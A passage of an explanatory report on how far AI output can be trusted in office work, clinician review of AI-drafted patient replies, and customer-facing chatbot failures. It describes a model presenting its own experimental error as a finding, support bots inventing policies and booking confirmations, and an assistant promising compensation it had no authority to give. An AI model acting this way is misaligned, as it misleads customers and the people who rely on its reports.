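They then compared the ratings with the software's scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the documents in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.63 overall, but 0.47 for documents whose length had changed by no more than a fifth, where the damage is less obvious. The square of 0.47 is 0.22, so for these documents the ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in actual damage. Simple measures of overlapping text, which cost nothing to run, reached about 0.40.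 Model judges also tended to rate documents too highly when they looked like the original but contained serious errors.

A single overall rating isn't the best way to use a reviewer, and a model that had to list every changed entry might do better. But the judge also had an advantage, because it could see exactly what the finished document should contain, while somebody checking a real edit has only the old version and the instruction to compare it with.

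GPT-5.4's ratings cost less than half a cent per document. Laban and colleagues considered that too expensive for large experiments, but it is far less than the $1.33 for a clerk's two-minute check in the earlier example. For a company, the problem is the errors the second model misses and the correct text it flags as wrong.

A second model's missed errors and false alarms both matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a ledger of 1,000 entries contains 20 errors. The model catches 70% of them, or 14, and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 correct entries, or 49. If a clerk reviews the 63 flagged entries and decides each one correctly, six errors remain. If the model edits the ledger itself, fixing the 14 errors but making the 49 correct entries it flagged wrong, the ledger ends up with 55 errors, almost three times as many as it started with. A second model should therefore report problems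 rather than edit the file. Rewriting the file would also add another edit of the kind that causes damage in DELEGATE-52.

The 70% catch rate may also be too optimistic, because even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes, such as the one about a tenant's floor area in APEX-Accounting. If the second model misses half of the first model's errors because it would have made them too, and catches 70% of the rest, its overall catch rate is 35%. A company can measure the actual rate only by testing the second model on errors the first has made, because errors planted in a test file may be much easier to find.

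#### Models judging their own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing charts, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee and had one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

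Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The test leaves out at least one task that AI did well, basic chart-making, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

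In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It missed its own mistake and presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A second model that read only the finished report could easily have accepted this, because the numbers were real and the conclusion seemed to follow from them. A reviewer could find the mistake only by asking how the experiment was set up.

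*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later test by Epoch of those two models and four others. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of overall model capabilities. A model that can't do a job to that standard may still be able to find faults in the work, but a company would need to test this before relying on it. Epoch's tasks also need more judgement than checking an invoice, so the results are weaker evidence about work with a clear right answer.

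#### Checks that have something to compare with

Automated checking has worked better where the checker had independent evidence, as when Vasudevan and Natarajan compared credit card statements with the company's own records. The model that graded APEX-Accounting had a list of what a correct answer must contain, and it agreed closely with human experts. Feedback from software is less dependable. In tests by Tumpati and colleagues, it helped some models correct their balance sheets but made others worse at noticing contradictions.

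These results suggest that a second model is better at checking records when the question is narrow. It can probably give a useful answer if the company shows it an invoice and the supplier's record and asks whether the account numbers match. Asking whether the ledger still looks right is much closer to the rating task that GPT-5.4 did badly. When the evidence is a number in a database, ordinary software can compare it more reliably, so the company needs the second model only for texts such as contracts and emails.

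### People doing the same office work

Clerks damage files too, and the DELEGATE-52 scores don't show how a person would do over 20 edits. In July 2026, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compared people and models directly on 100 office tasks in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*. The researchers, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, took requests that office workers had proposed, then changed them to protect privacy. Most tasks call for a text document, a presentation or a spreadsheet. For the human baseline, 20 junior workers did the tasks without AI, taking 2.3 hours per task on average.

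Software marked the finished files. A file that didn't open, couldn't be edited or failed another basic test of usability scored zero. Otherwise it earned points for each requirement it met and lost points for unintended damage:

score = max(0, points earned − points lost) / maximum points

If a task is worth 40 points, and an agent earns 22 but loses 6 for overwriting a table, it scores 40%.

| Who did the work | Average score | Cost per task | Time per task |
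|---|---|---|---|
| Junior workers | 27.8% | $6.86 | 2.3 hours |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | $1.48 | 31 minutes |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | $0.22 | 12 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | $0.77 | 23 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | $0.61 | 11 minutes |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | $1.76 | 2.3 hours |

The human score is low partly because the researchers chose long, difficult tasks and marked them strictly. Even so, it somewhat overstates how well one person would do, because at least two people did each task and the researchers used only the better result. The gap between a typical junior worker and these models is therefore probably smaller than ten points. All five models are Chinese, and the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might have narrowed the gap further.

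Both people and AI models often failed tasks completely. People scored zero on 29% of tasks, even counting only the better of two attempts. Among the models, Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest rate of zero scores, at 38%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M3 scored zero on about half the tasks. Some of these failures would be obvious to anyone who opened the file, so even a quick human check would stop them from reaching a customer.

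How an agent edits the files made a large difference. In a separate comparison using Kimi K2.6, an agent that worked only through code scored 14.4%, one that only clicked and typed in the office programs scored 0.8%, and one that combined the two scored 13.8%. This doesn't contradict the poor results for tools in DELEGATE-52, which compared using tools with writing out the new file directly. But it suggests that a company should be wary of an agent that operates its spreadsheets through the screen.

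Qwen3.7-Plus costs $6.64 less per task than a junior worker, so it saves money if checking and repairing its file costs less than that. But with an average score of 17.5%, a person would often have to redo most of the task, and would first have to find which parts of the file were wrong.

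## Replies to patients, drafted by AI and sent by clinicians

The best evidence on how many of AI's errors people catch, and how long the checking takes, comes from hospitals. Clinicians (doctors, nurses, pharmacists and others) answer patients through online portals, and in many hospitals a language model drafts the replies. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 American health systems use AI to help with these messages. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020.

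Much of the correspondence between patients and clinicians is routine, covering refills, paperwork and appointments. Hospital software records when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, so researchers can measure how long real replies take.

### From the message to the reply

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe how drafting worked at Stanford in the summer of 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then drafted a reply from the instructions for that category, the message, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose either "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

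At the University of California San Diego, the draft usually appeared within a minute. If it took more than four minutes, the physician saw the patient's message without a draft. By default, the hospital's software added a line to each reply saying that the named physician had reviewed and edited it. Because the line was automatic, it doesn't show how carefully anyone read the draft.

In all of these cases, the AI only drafts replies. In the Dutch city of Groningen, the hospital's software doesn't even let clinicians send a draft directly from the screen where it appears.

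### What the drafts got wrong

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) estimated what would happen if nobody edited the drafts. In 2023, they had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists in Boston wrote their own replies, then edited and rated GPT-4's drafts.

In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the oncologist thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was, or didn't make the urgency clear. Errors of medical knowledge were less of a problem. A business letter can fail in the same way if it explains the terms of a contract but doesn't tell the customer that the deadline is today.

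Other drafts made promises. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft from San Diego that offered to write a new prescription for a dose the pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the pleasantries but replaced the offer with a question about the side effects of such a high dose. The equivalent in the reply to the supplier would be agreeing to a new price because the supplier's email proposed one.

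### Twenty physicians and four errors

These physicians changed the drafts they were unhappy with, but that doesn't show how many errors they overlooked. Biro and colleagues measured this in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI drafts and edited the drafts as they saw fit. Four of the drafts contained errors:

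- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty drafts they were given. Each error got past at least 13 of them. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply to a fictional patient.

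Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A company that assumes edited drafts have been checked would therefore overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch.

The physicians didn't notice how much they were missing. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

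The study is small, and four errors can't represent every mistake a model makes. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, or more careful because researchers were watching. The results also don't show how often the same physicians would have made such mistakes when writing replies themselves. Still, experts working in their own field caught only one-third of the errors, so a company shouldn't assume its staff catch most of them.

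### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias probably explains much of this result. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and a physician who has just approved several good drafts has little reason to check the next one closely. Biro and colleagues note that complacency increases as a system becomes more reliable.

A better model can therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes an error in 6% of its drafts and reviewers catch half of them, so 3% of replies go out with an error. A newer model makes errors in only 3% of drafts, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch only a fifth of them. Then 2.4% of replies go out with an error, which is only a fifth fewer than before, even though the model's error rate has halved.

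A draft also influences what the reviewer thinks the answer should be. The Boston oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 160 for the edited versions. Chen and colleagues found that the edited versions were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the oncologists' own replies.

The oncologists also agreed with each other more when they had a draft, scoring 0.52 instead of 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. This could be an improvement, since patients with the same problem should get similar advice. But it also suggests that the oncologists adopted GPT-4's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. If so, a second reviewer who sees the same draft may well miss the same errors as the first.

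Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which tested a second model as a checker, notes that busy clinicians would have to look beyond the patient's question and work through their own checklist. The blood clot case was an error of this kind. Every sentence in such a reply can be reasonable even though the reply never tells the patient to get help immediately.

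People do much better at some other kinds of review. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Unlike reviewers of drafted replies, clinicians who check notes of their own words or visits know what the notes should contain, and they expect to find errors when errors are that common.

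### What a low catch rate does to the value of review

In the earlier example, with a 2% error rate and a loss of $200 per error, a $1.33 check was worth $2.80 because reviewers caught 70% of the errors. With the physicians' catch rate it is worth

0.02 × 1/3 × $200 = $1.33

so the company only breaks even. If an error costs less than $200, it loses money on every check. At the 88% achieved on the speech recognition notes, the same check would be worth $3.52. A company that doesn't know its catch rate can't tell which of these cases it is in.

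Having physicians check AI-drafted replies to patients is worth the cost even if they miss most of the dangerous ones. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, a two-minute check costs $4. If 7.1% of drafts are dangerous and the physician catches a third of them, checking saves money as long as a dangerous reply costs more than about $170, and severe harm to a patient costs far more. But about 47 of the 71 dangerous drafts in every 1,000 would still be sent.

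This calculation combines two unrelated studies and assumes that physicians send every draft, so it isn't an estimate of what happens in hospitals. But it shows that review can be well worth doing and still leave too many errors.

### Whether drafts save time

Clinicians usually didn't use the early drafts. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians for five weeks. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. In primary care, pharmacists did so 44% of the time, and physicians and other senior practitioners did so 15% of the time.

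Clinicians who start from an AI draft often edit it before sending. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists a trial in which clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and finds low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings in live pilots.

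The San Diego study gives the strongest evidence on whether drafts save time because it assigned physicians at random. Of 52 volunteers, 25 got drafts immediately and 27 got them three weeks later, while 70 colleagues worked without them. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with drafts spent 21.8% more time reading before they started a reply. They spent 5.9% less time writing, which could easily be chance, and their replies were 17.9% longer.

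The Groningen study shows where the time goes. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians in the spring of 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but in more than half of those they kept almost none of it. These are the median times:

| How the clinician replied | Reading before the reply | Writing | Total |
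|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, keeping almost none of it | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, keeping more of it | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

A useful draft saved 14 seconds of writing but came with 19 more seconds of reading. (These figures compare medians, so they don't add up to the difference in total time, which was about equal with and without a draft.) Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages may differ in difficulty between rows.

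*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study by New York researchers led by Soumik Mandal, covers 75 staff from October 2023 to August 2024. The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a saving of 24 seconds, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But staff used only 19.4% of the drafts they saw, leaving about four unused for each one used. Spending more than six seconds on each unused draft would cancel the saving.

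Reading a draft probably takes longer than that. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never got an answer. A company could avoid much of this waste by using AI to draft only the kinds of letter for which its staff usually keep the draft.

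More recent evidence on whether drafts save clinicians time is mixed. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, reports that clinicians with drafts did no less work after hours. It is less clear whether they replied faster, because the headline links drafts to faster replies but the article's summary mentions an increase in turnaround time.

Some clinicians still found their work less mentally demanding with drafts. At Stanford, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, although the time per reply didn't change significantly. The size of this benefit is uncertain because fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys and there was no control group. It is a reasonable benefit to pay for, but it wouldn't reduce the number of staff a company needs.

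### Newer models

Most of these results come from GPT-4. Clinicians rate drafts from later models much higher, at least when the models can search the patient's records. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic compared three systems' draft replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. One system was Epic's, which is built into the hospital's record software. The other two used a model to retrieve information from two of the hospital's databases, and either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reply.

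| System | Quality (1 to 5) | Editing effort (1 to 4, lower is better) | Ratings of "no editing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's drafts | 2.95 | 2.38 | about 28% |
| GPT-4.1 with record search | 4.27 | 1.46 | about 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with record search | 4.39 | 1.41 | about 70% |

The study compares whole systems, so the improvement may come as much from the record search as from the models. A company might therefore try giving the model the contract, the order and the earlier letters before paying for a stronger model. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

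A draft rated "no editing" may still contain errors, however, because clinicians also give that rating when they overlook an error, and the physicians in the simulation overlooked most of the errors. Correctness improved less than completeness and empathy, and the clinicians agreed with each other least about correctness. The researchers had left out messages that depended on attachments or other information the models couldn't see, which probably made the task easier.

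Another study from 2026 is less favorable. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A small model, trained for the purpose, matched the content of the two texts, which gave two measures:

recall = matched content / (matched content + content the clinician would add)

precision = matched content / (matched content + content the clinician would delete)

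For 300 real messages, three small open models without special training drafted replies that contained, on average, 26% of what the clinician wanted to say (recall), and only 7% of the drafted text was worth keeping (precision). The models were especially poor at asking patients for more information. Training them on 144,000 earlier conversations roughly doubled precision but lowered recall to 16%. The researchers also tested larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a smaller set. According to the urgent care journal JUCM, the best models in the study cut the expected editing work by 25% to 26%.

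Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) says that editing a draft may take physicians longer than writing the reply. That is possible, but the study estimated the work from the texts without timing anyone. Its combined score also counts deletions and additions equally, although deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one.

A more basic problem is that the comparison treats one clinician's reply as the right answer. The Boston oncologists barely agreed with each other when they wrote unaided, so a draft can differ from a clinician's reply and still be good. The Dartmouth scores are therefore a better measure of how much a particular clinician would want to change than of how many drafts are wrong.

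Newer drafts are probably better than those from 2023, but it is hard to say how far the rate of dangerous errors has fallen. The Mayo study didn't rate harm the way the Boston study did, and neither 2026 study measured how many errors clinicians caught.

### Replies that no clinician sees

Some hospitals now let AI answer administrative questions by itself. At the Medical University of South Carolina, an agent called Emily helps patients manage appointments and answers nonclinical questions (HealthTech, 2026). At Overlake, a hospital in Washington state, agents answer questions on the website using the hospital's own information. *Washington hospital deploys AI agents to streamline patient access* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that these agents resolve nearly 90% of inquiries.

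Neither report gives an error rate. If a patient gets the wrong opening hours and leaves the website satisfied, the query may still count as "resolved". The touchless rate for invoices has the same weakness.

A 2023 study summarized by Hu and colleagues tested simple questions separately. GPT-4 answered all 20 simple administrative questions appropriately and completely, but only 75% of 20 complex medical ones. This supports starting with the simple questions. But 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, so the test is far too small to justify removing the reviewer.

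### Business mail

The time demands should carry over to business mail fairly directly, because a clerk also has to read the incoming letter, read the draft and decide whether to keep it. Routine details may take up more of that time than difficult letters do. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports that edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A company might therefore save more time by connecting the drafting software to its calendar and order system than by improving its answers to unusual letters.

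The rate at which physicians catch errors in drafts is harder to apply to other correspondence, because physicians have years of training in the subject of their letters, while a junior clerk may have little in contract law. AI drafts can also move work to less expert reviewers. AMA's *Never terse, always on* reports that staff at Ochsner Health in Louisiana can use AI drafts to handle the vast majority of patient comments for the doctor. This saves the doctor time, but the staff checking the drafts may know less about what a reply should contain.

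Many errors in business mail, however, are easier to check for than errors in a diagnosis. If a draft confirms a payment of $12,500 to a supplier whose invoice is for $1,250, the clerk can catch the error by comparing the two amounts. The clerk would probably do much worse at spotting the problem in a draft that accepts new delivery terms without mentioning that the contract forbids them.

The average clinician in the Stanford study sent 79 replies in five weeks, while a clerk in a busy customer service department may send that many in a day or two. The clerk gets more practice, but automation bias should be strongest under these conditions, because the clerk sees many more good drafts in a row and has less time for each.

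The stakes are usually lower in business letters than in replies to patients, which weakens the case for checking everything. It makes more sense for a company to have reviewers focus on letters that promise money, change a contract or answer a complaint, and look up the key facts in those letters instead of reading for tone. Reviewers could also decide on an answer before they open the draft. This ought to reduce the draft's influence, although these studies didn't test it.

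A company can measure its own catch rate the way Biro and colleagues did, by planting errors in drafts and stopping those drafts before they reach a customer. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If staff catch 14 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. The planted errors should include omissions and unauthorized promises as well as wrong figures, since a test made up only of typos would measure only proofreading.

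## Answers sent to customers without review

When a company sends AI-written replies without review, the customer is the first person to read them. Unlike a clinician checking a draft, the customer usually doesn't know the right answer, so a wrong answer can easily go unnoticed until someone has acted on it.

### A refund the airline didn't offer

The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the immediate family.

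The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced fare by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the airline's website. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about late requests. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November.

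Moffatt exchanged emails with the airline for months, and in February 2023 sent it a screenshot of the chat. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon instead, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it.

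The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

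Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

He awarded $650.88 in damages, which he calculated as the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. He made two addition errors. The tickets cost $1,640.36 together, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare with taxes comes to $464.23, not $474.23. The damages should have been $670.88.

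The case is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT came out, so it may have been an older kind that picks from prewritten answers. If so, an employee probably wrote the false rule or forgot to update it.

### A login rule that didn't exist

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam". According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as "a core security feature". Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that an AI system had written the email and that the policy did not exist.

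The real cause was a timing bug that created unwanted login sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register's report. Anysphere had also recently changed its session security.

Customers shared the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Goldman describes "a wave of cancellations", while eWeek reports that some users threatened to cancel, so the company's losses are uncertain. Cofounder Michael Truell apologized on both sites and confirmed that customers could use Cursor on several machines.

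Anysphere refunded the developer who had raised the issue, fixed the bug and started labelling AI replies in its email support. The labels address one of the main complaints, that customers had mistaken "Sam" for a person, and may also make customers more sceptical. But labels can't help customers tell a real policy from an invented one, and none of the changes added human review before replies are sent. Truell wrote that the company used AI-assisted responses as "the first filter" for support emails.

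Some later complaints on Cursor's forum describe similar problems. In the thread *Cursor customer support is really bad*, one customer reports paying for four months of a subscription without using it. A "Billing Support Executive" then refused a refund, citing a clause that wasn't in the terms of service. The customer believed bots wrote all the support emails, but a careless employee could have made the same mistake.

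### A burial date

In the third incident, a family relied on a general-purpose assistant rather than a company's support system. A man surnamed Shi, who lives in Jiashan in eastern China, lost his mother on 17 April 2026. The family hired a feng shui master, an adviser on auspicious places and dates, who chose 20 April for the burial, according to the China.com (中华网) report *男子问AI下葬日期办完后起诉平台 信任破裂引发争议* (2026). Shi objected because local custom calls for burial on the third day, and 20 April was the fourth. He asked Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, which recommended 19 April, and he persuaded the family to accept it.

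Shi discovered the problem when he went back to Doubao to ask what time of day would be suitable for the burial. It suggested between 7 and 9, but the same answer said that 19 April was not a suitable date. He asked several more times, and each answer ruled out the 19th. By then the family had told relatives and friends, so they went ahead. This account comes from *男子问AI选母亲下葬日* (2026) in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), which relays the original report by the local broadcaster in Jiaxing.

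Soon afterwards, a relative was seriously injured in a road accident, and the family blamed the burial date. The date didn't cause the accident, but Doubao's answer plausibly strained family relationships. Nobody has estimated the monetary value of that harm. Shi complained to the company, got no reply, and used Doubao to help draft a lawsuit seeking an apology and compensation. He hasn't disclosed the sum, according to *因AI信息前后矛盾影响家庭关系，男子起诉平台要求赔礼道歉* (2026), from the technology site ITHome (IT之家).

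According to ITHome, Shi used Doubao almost every day, including to organize contracts and other files. His mistake would be easy to repeat in an office. If he had asked the question twice before telling the relatives, he would probably have noticed the contradiction in time, although the conflict alone wouldn't have shown him which answer was right. A company whose software automatically sends the first answer has no chance to compare answers before the customer receives one.

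### How an invented rule convinces people

The Cursor case shows most clearly how these errors happen. A customer asks a question that the company's documents don't answer, or the software fails to find the answer in them. The model writes a reply anyway, because its training rewards plausible text. A rule limiting the number of devices is plausible in a support email, since many subscriptions have one. Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Goldman that without the right constraints AI will "confidently" fill in gaps with unsupported information.

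The customer then reads an invented rule in the same tone as a real one. In Cursor's case, the rule also seemed plausible because a one-device limit would cause exactly the logouts the customer had asked about. An invented explanation of a real problem can be more convincing than an invented fact because it fits what the customer has already seen.

Doubao may have produced its first answer in a similar way. If the day of death counts as the first day, 19 April was the third, so the date fits the local custom. The model may have applied that custom without accounting for the traditional calendar of lucky and unlucky days. Shi told the broadcaster that the answer had seemed very reasonable to him.

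The Air Canada case fits this pattern only in part. As in the other cases, a customer acted on a confident statement. But here the correct rule was available one click away, and nobody outside the airline knows how the chatbot produced its answer.

Models can invent actions and promises as well as rules. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news outlet, reports that in May 2026 the AI assistant Doubao made up confirmations of restaurant reservations. A year earlier, another assistant offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry under the company's name and proposed a date and place for the signing. A model can write a confirmation whether or not anyone has booked a table. Software that sends a confirmation only after the booking system returns a reservation number would prevent that error.

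Invented rules are harder to block. A company can require the model to cite a passage from the company's own documents for every rule it states, and to send the question to a person if it can't find one. That would probably have stopped the email from "Sam", because no passage about a device limit existed. A person or a second model also has to compare the passage with the reply, since Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its own answer.

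When a company changes its software or prices, many customers write about the same thing before anyone has updated the documents. A model can then give all of them the same false answer within an hour. A human support clerk may not know the answer either, but is likely to ask a developer after getting the same odd complaint five times. A low error rate measured in a quiet month is therefore not good evidence that the error rate will be low in the week after a change.

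Invented refusals probably go unnoticed for longer than invented promises. Moffatt was promised a refund, and the airline learned of the error when he asked for it. A customer who is told that no refund is possible may just give up. If the model wrongly tells the supplier from the earlier example that the company pays invoices after 90 days instead of 30, the supplier may just wait, and nobody at the company will learn of the error.

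### Who bears the loss

A company that lets AI answer its customers should expect to be responsible for the answers, at least in Canada and the UK. People often cite *Moffatt* first for this, but it carries limited legal weight. In a note to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls the ruling "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly. An airline that produced its contract terms and evidence of how it had tested the chatbot might do better.

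In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The regulator also advises businesses to label an AI agent if knowing that it isn't a person might affect customers' decisions, as it might have with "Sam".

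Claims for damages under English law work differently. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, set out how existing law applies to AI in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement isn't binding, but courts may find it persuasive. According to *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce rejects the comparison between AI and an employee. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs even if it did nothing wrong itself, but that liability doesn't extend to AI, because an AI tool isn't a person.

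The company can still be liable for its own carelessness. A court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a company's website as made on the company's behalf. It would then examine how carefully the company designed, tested and deployed the chatbot, not only the false answer. Records of tests and reviews could therefore decide a case. These records matter most in disputes between businesses, because the consumer guidance doesn't protect a supplier who relies on a false email about payment terms. That supplier would need a claim in contract or negligence.

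The company usually can't pass the loss on to whoever built the model. *AI liability clarified*, another report on the taskforce's statement, says that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. A company that wants protection from such losses has to negotiate it in its contract with the supplier.

People who rely on a general assistant have a much weaker position, as a Chinese case shows. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. It repeated the claim after Liang challenged it. When he presented proof, it replied that it would compensate him if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

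Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot make a binding promise by itself. The developer also hadn't authorized it to make promises on the company's behalf. A shop or airline that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds is in a different position, because it presents the chatbot as a source of information about its rules.

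In China, liability for generative AI is based on fault, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Providers have so far won when they could show that they used filters, warned users repeatedly and had reasonable technical safeguards, such as having the model look up documents before it answers. But the firm expects courts to demand more from companies that have more control over the system and benefit more from it commercially. That would help a customer suing a company over its own support replies.

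Shi's case raises similar issues. Doubao's terms describe its output as for reference only and make users responsible for decisions based on it. China.com's (中华网) *母亲去世 男子让AI选黄道吉日 软件推荐引发争议* (2026) covers the hearing in Jiashan, where Doubao's side denied any infringement and Shi's side argued that the terms were standard clauses that unfairly increased users' responsibility. A lawyer consulted for the original broadcast thought Shi would struggle because, besides showing that the answer was wrong, he has to prove that the company was at fault and that its fault caused his loss.

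These rules affect whether checking replies saves a company money. Air Canada's total of C$812 was worth about US$600. At $1.33 per check and a 70% catch rate, as assumed earlier, checking every reply would save money if more than about one in 316 contained an error that expensive. But few customers take a company to a tribunal. If only one false answer in 50 leads to such a claim and the others cost the company nothing, the average false answer costs it $12. At a 2% error rate, checking a reply then saves an average of 17 cents, less than the $1.33 it costs, so the company saves money by not checking and its customers bear most of the losses.

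Fines are meant to change that calculation. The Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses to keep a human in the loop, "actively checking" the agent's decisions. Its example of an agent that handles refunds is less strict, with an experienced person regularly reviewing exchanges with customers. A company could do this by sampling conversations after customers have read the replies.

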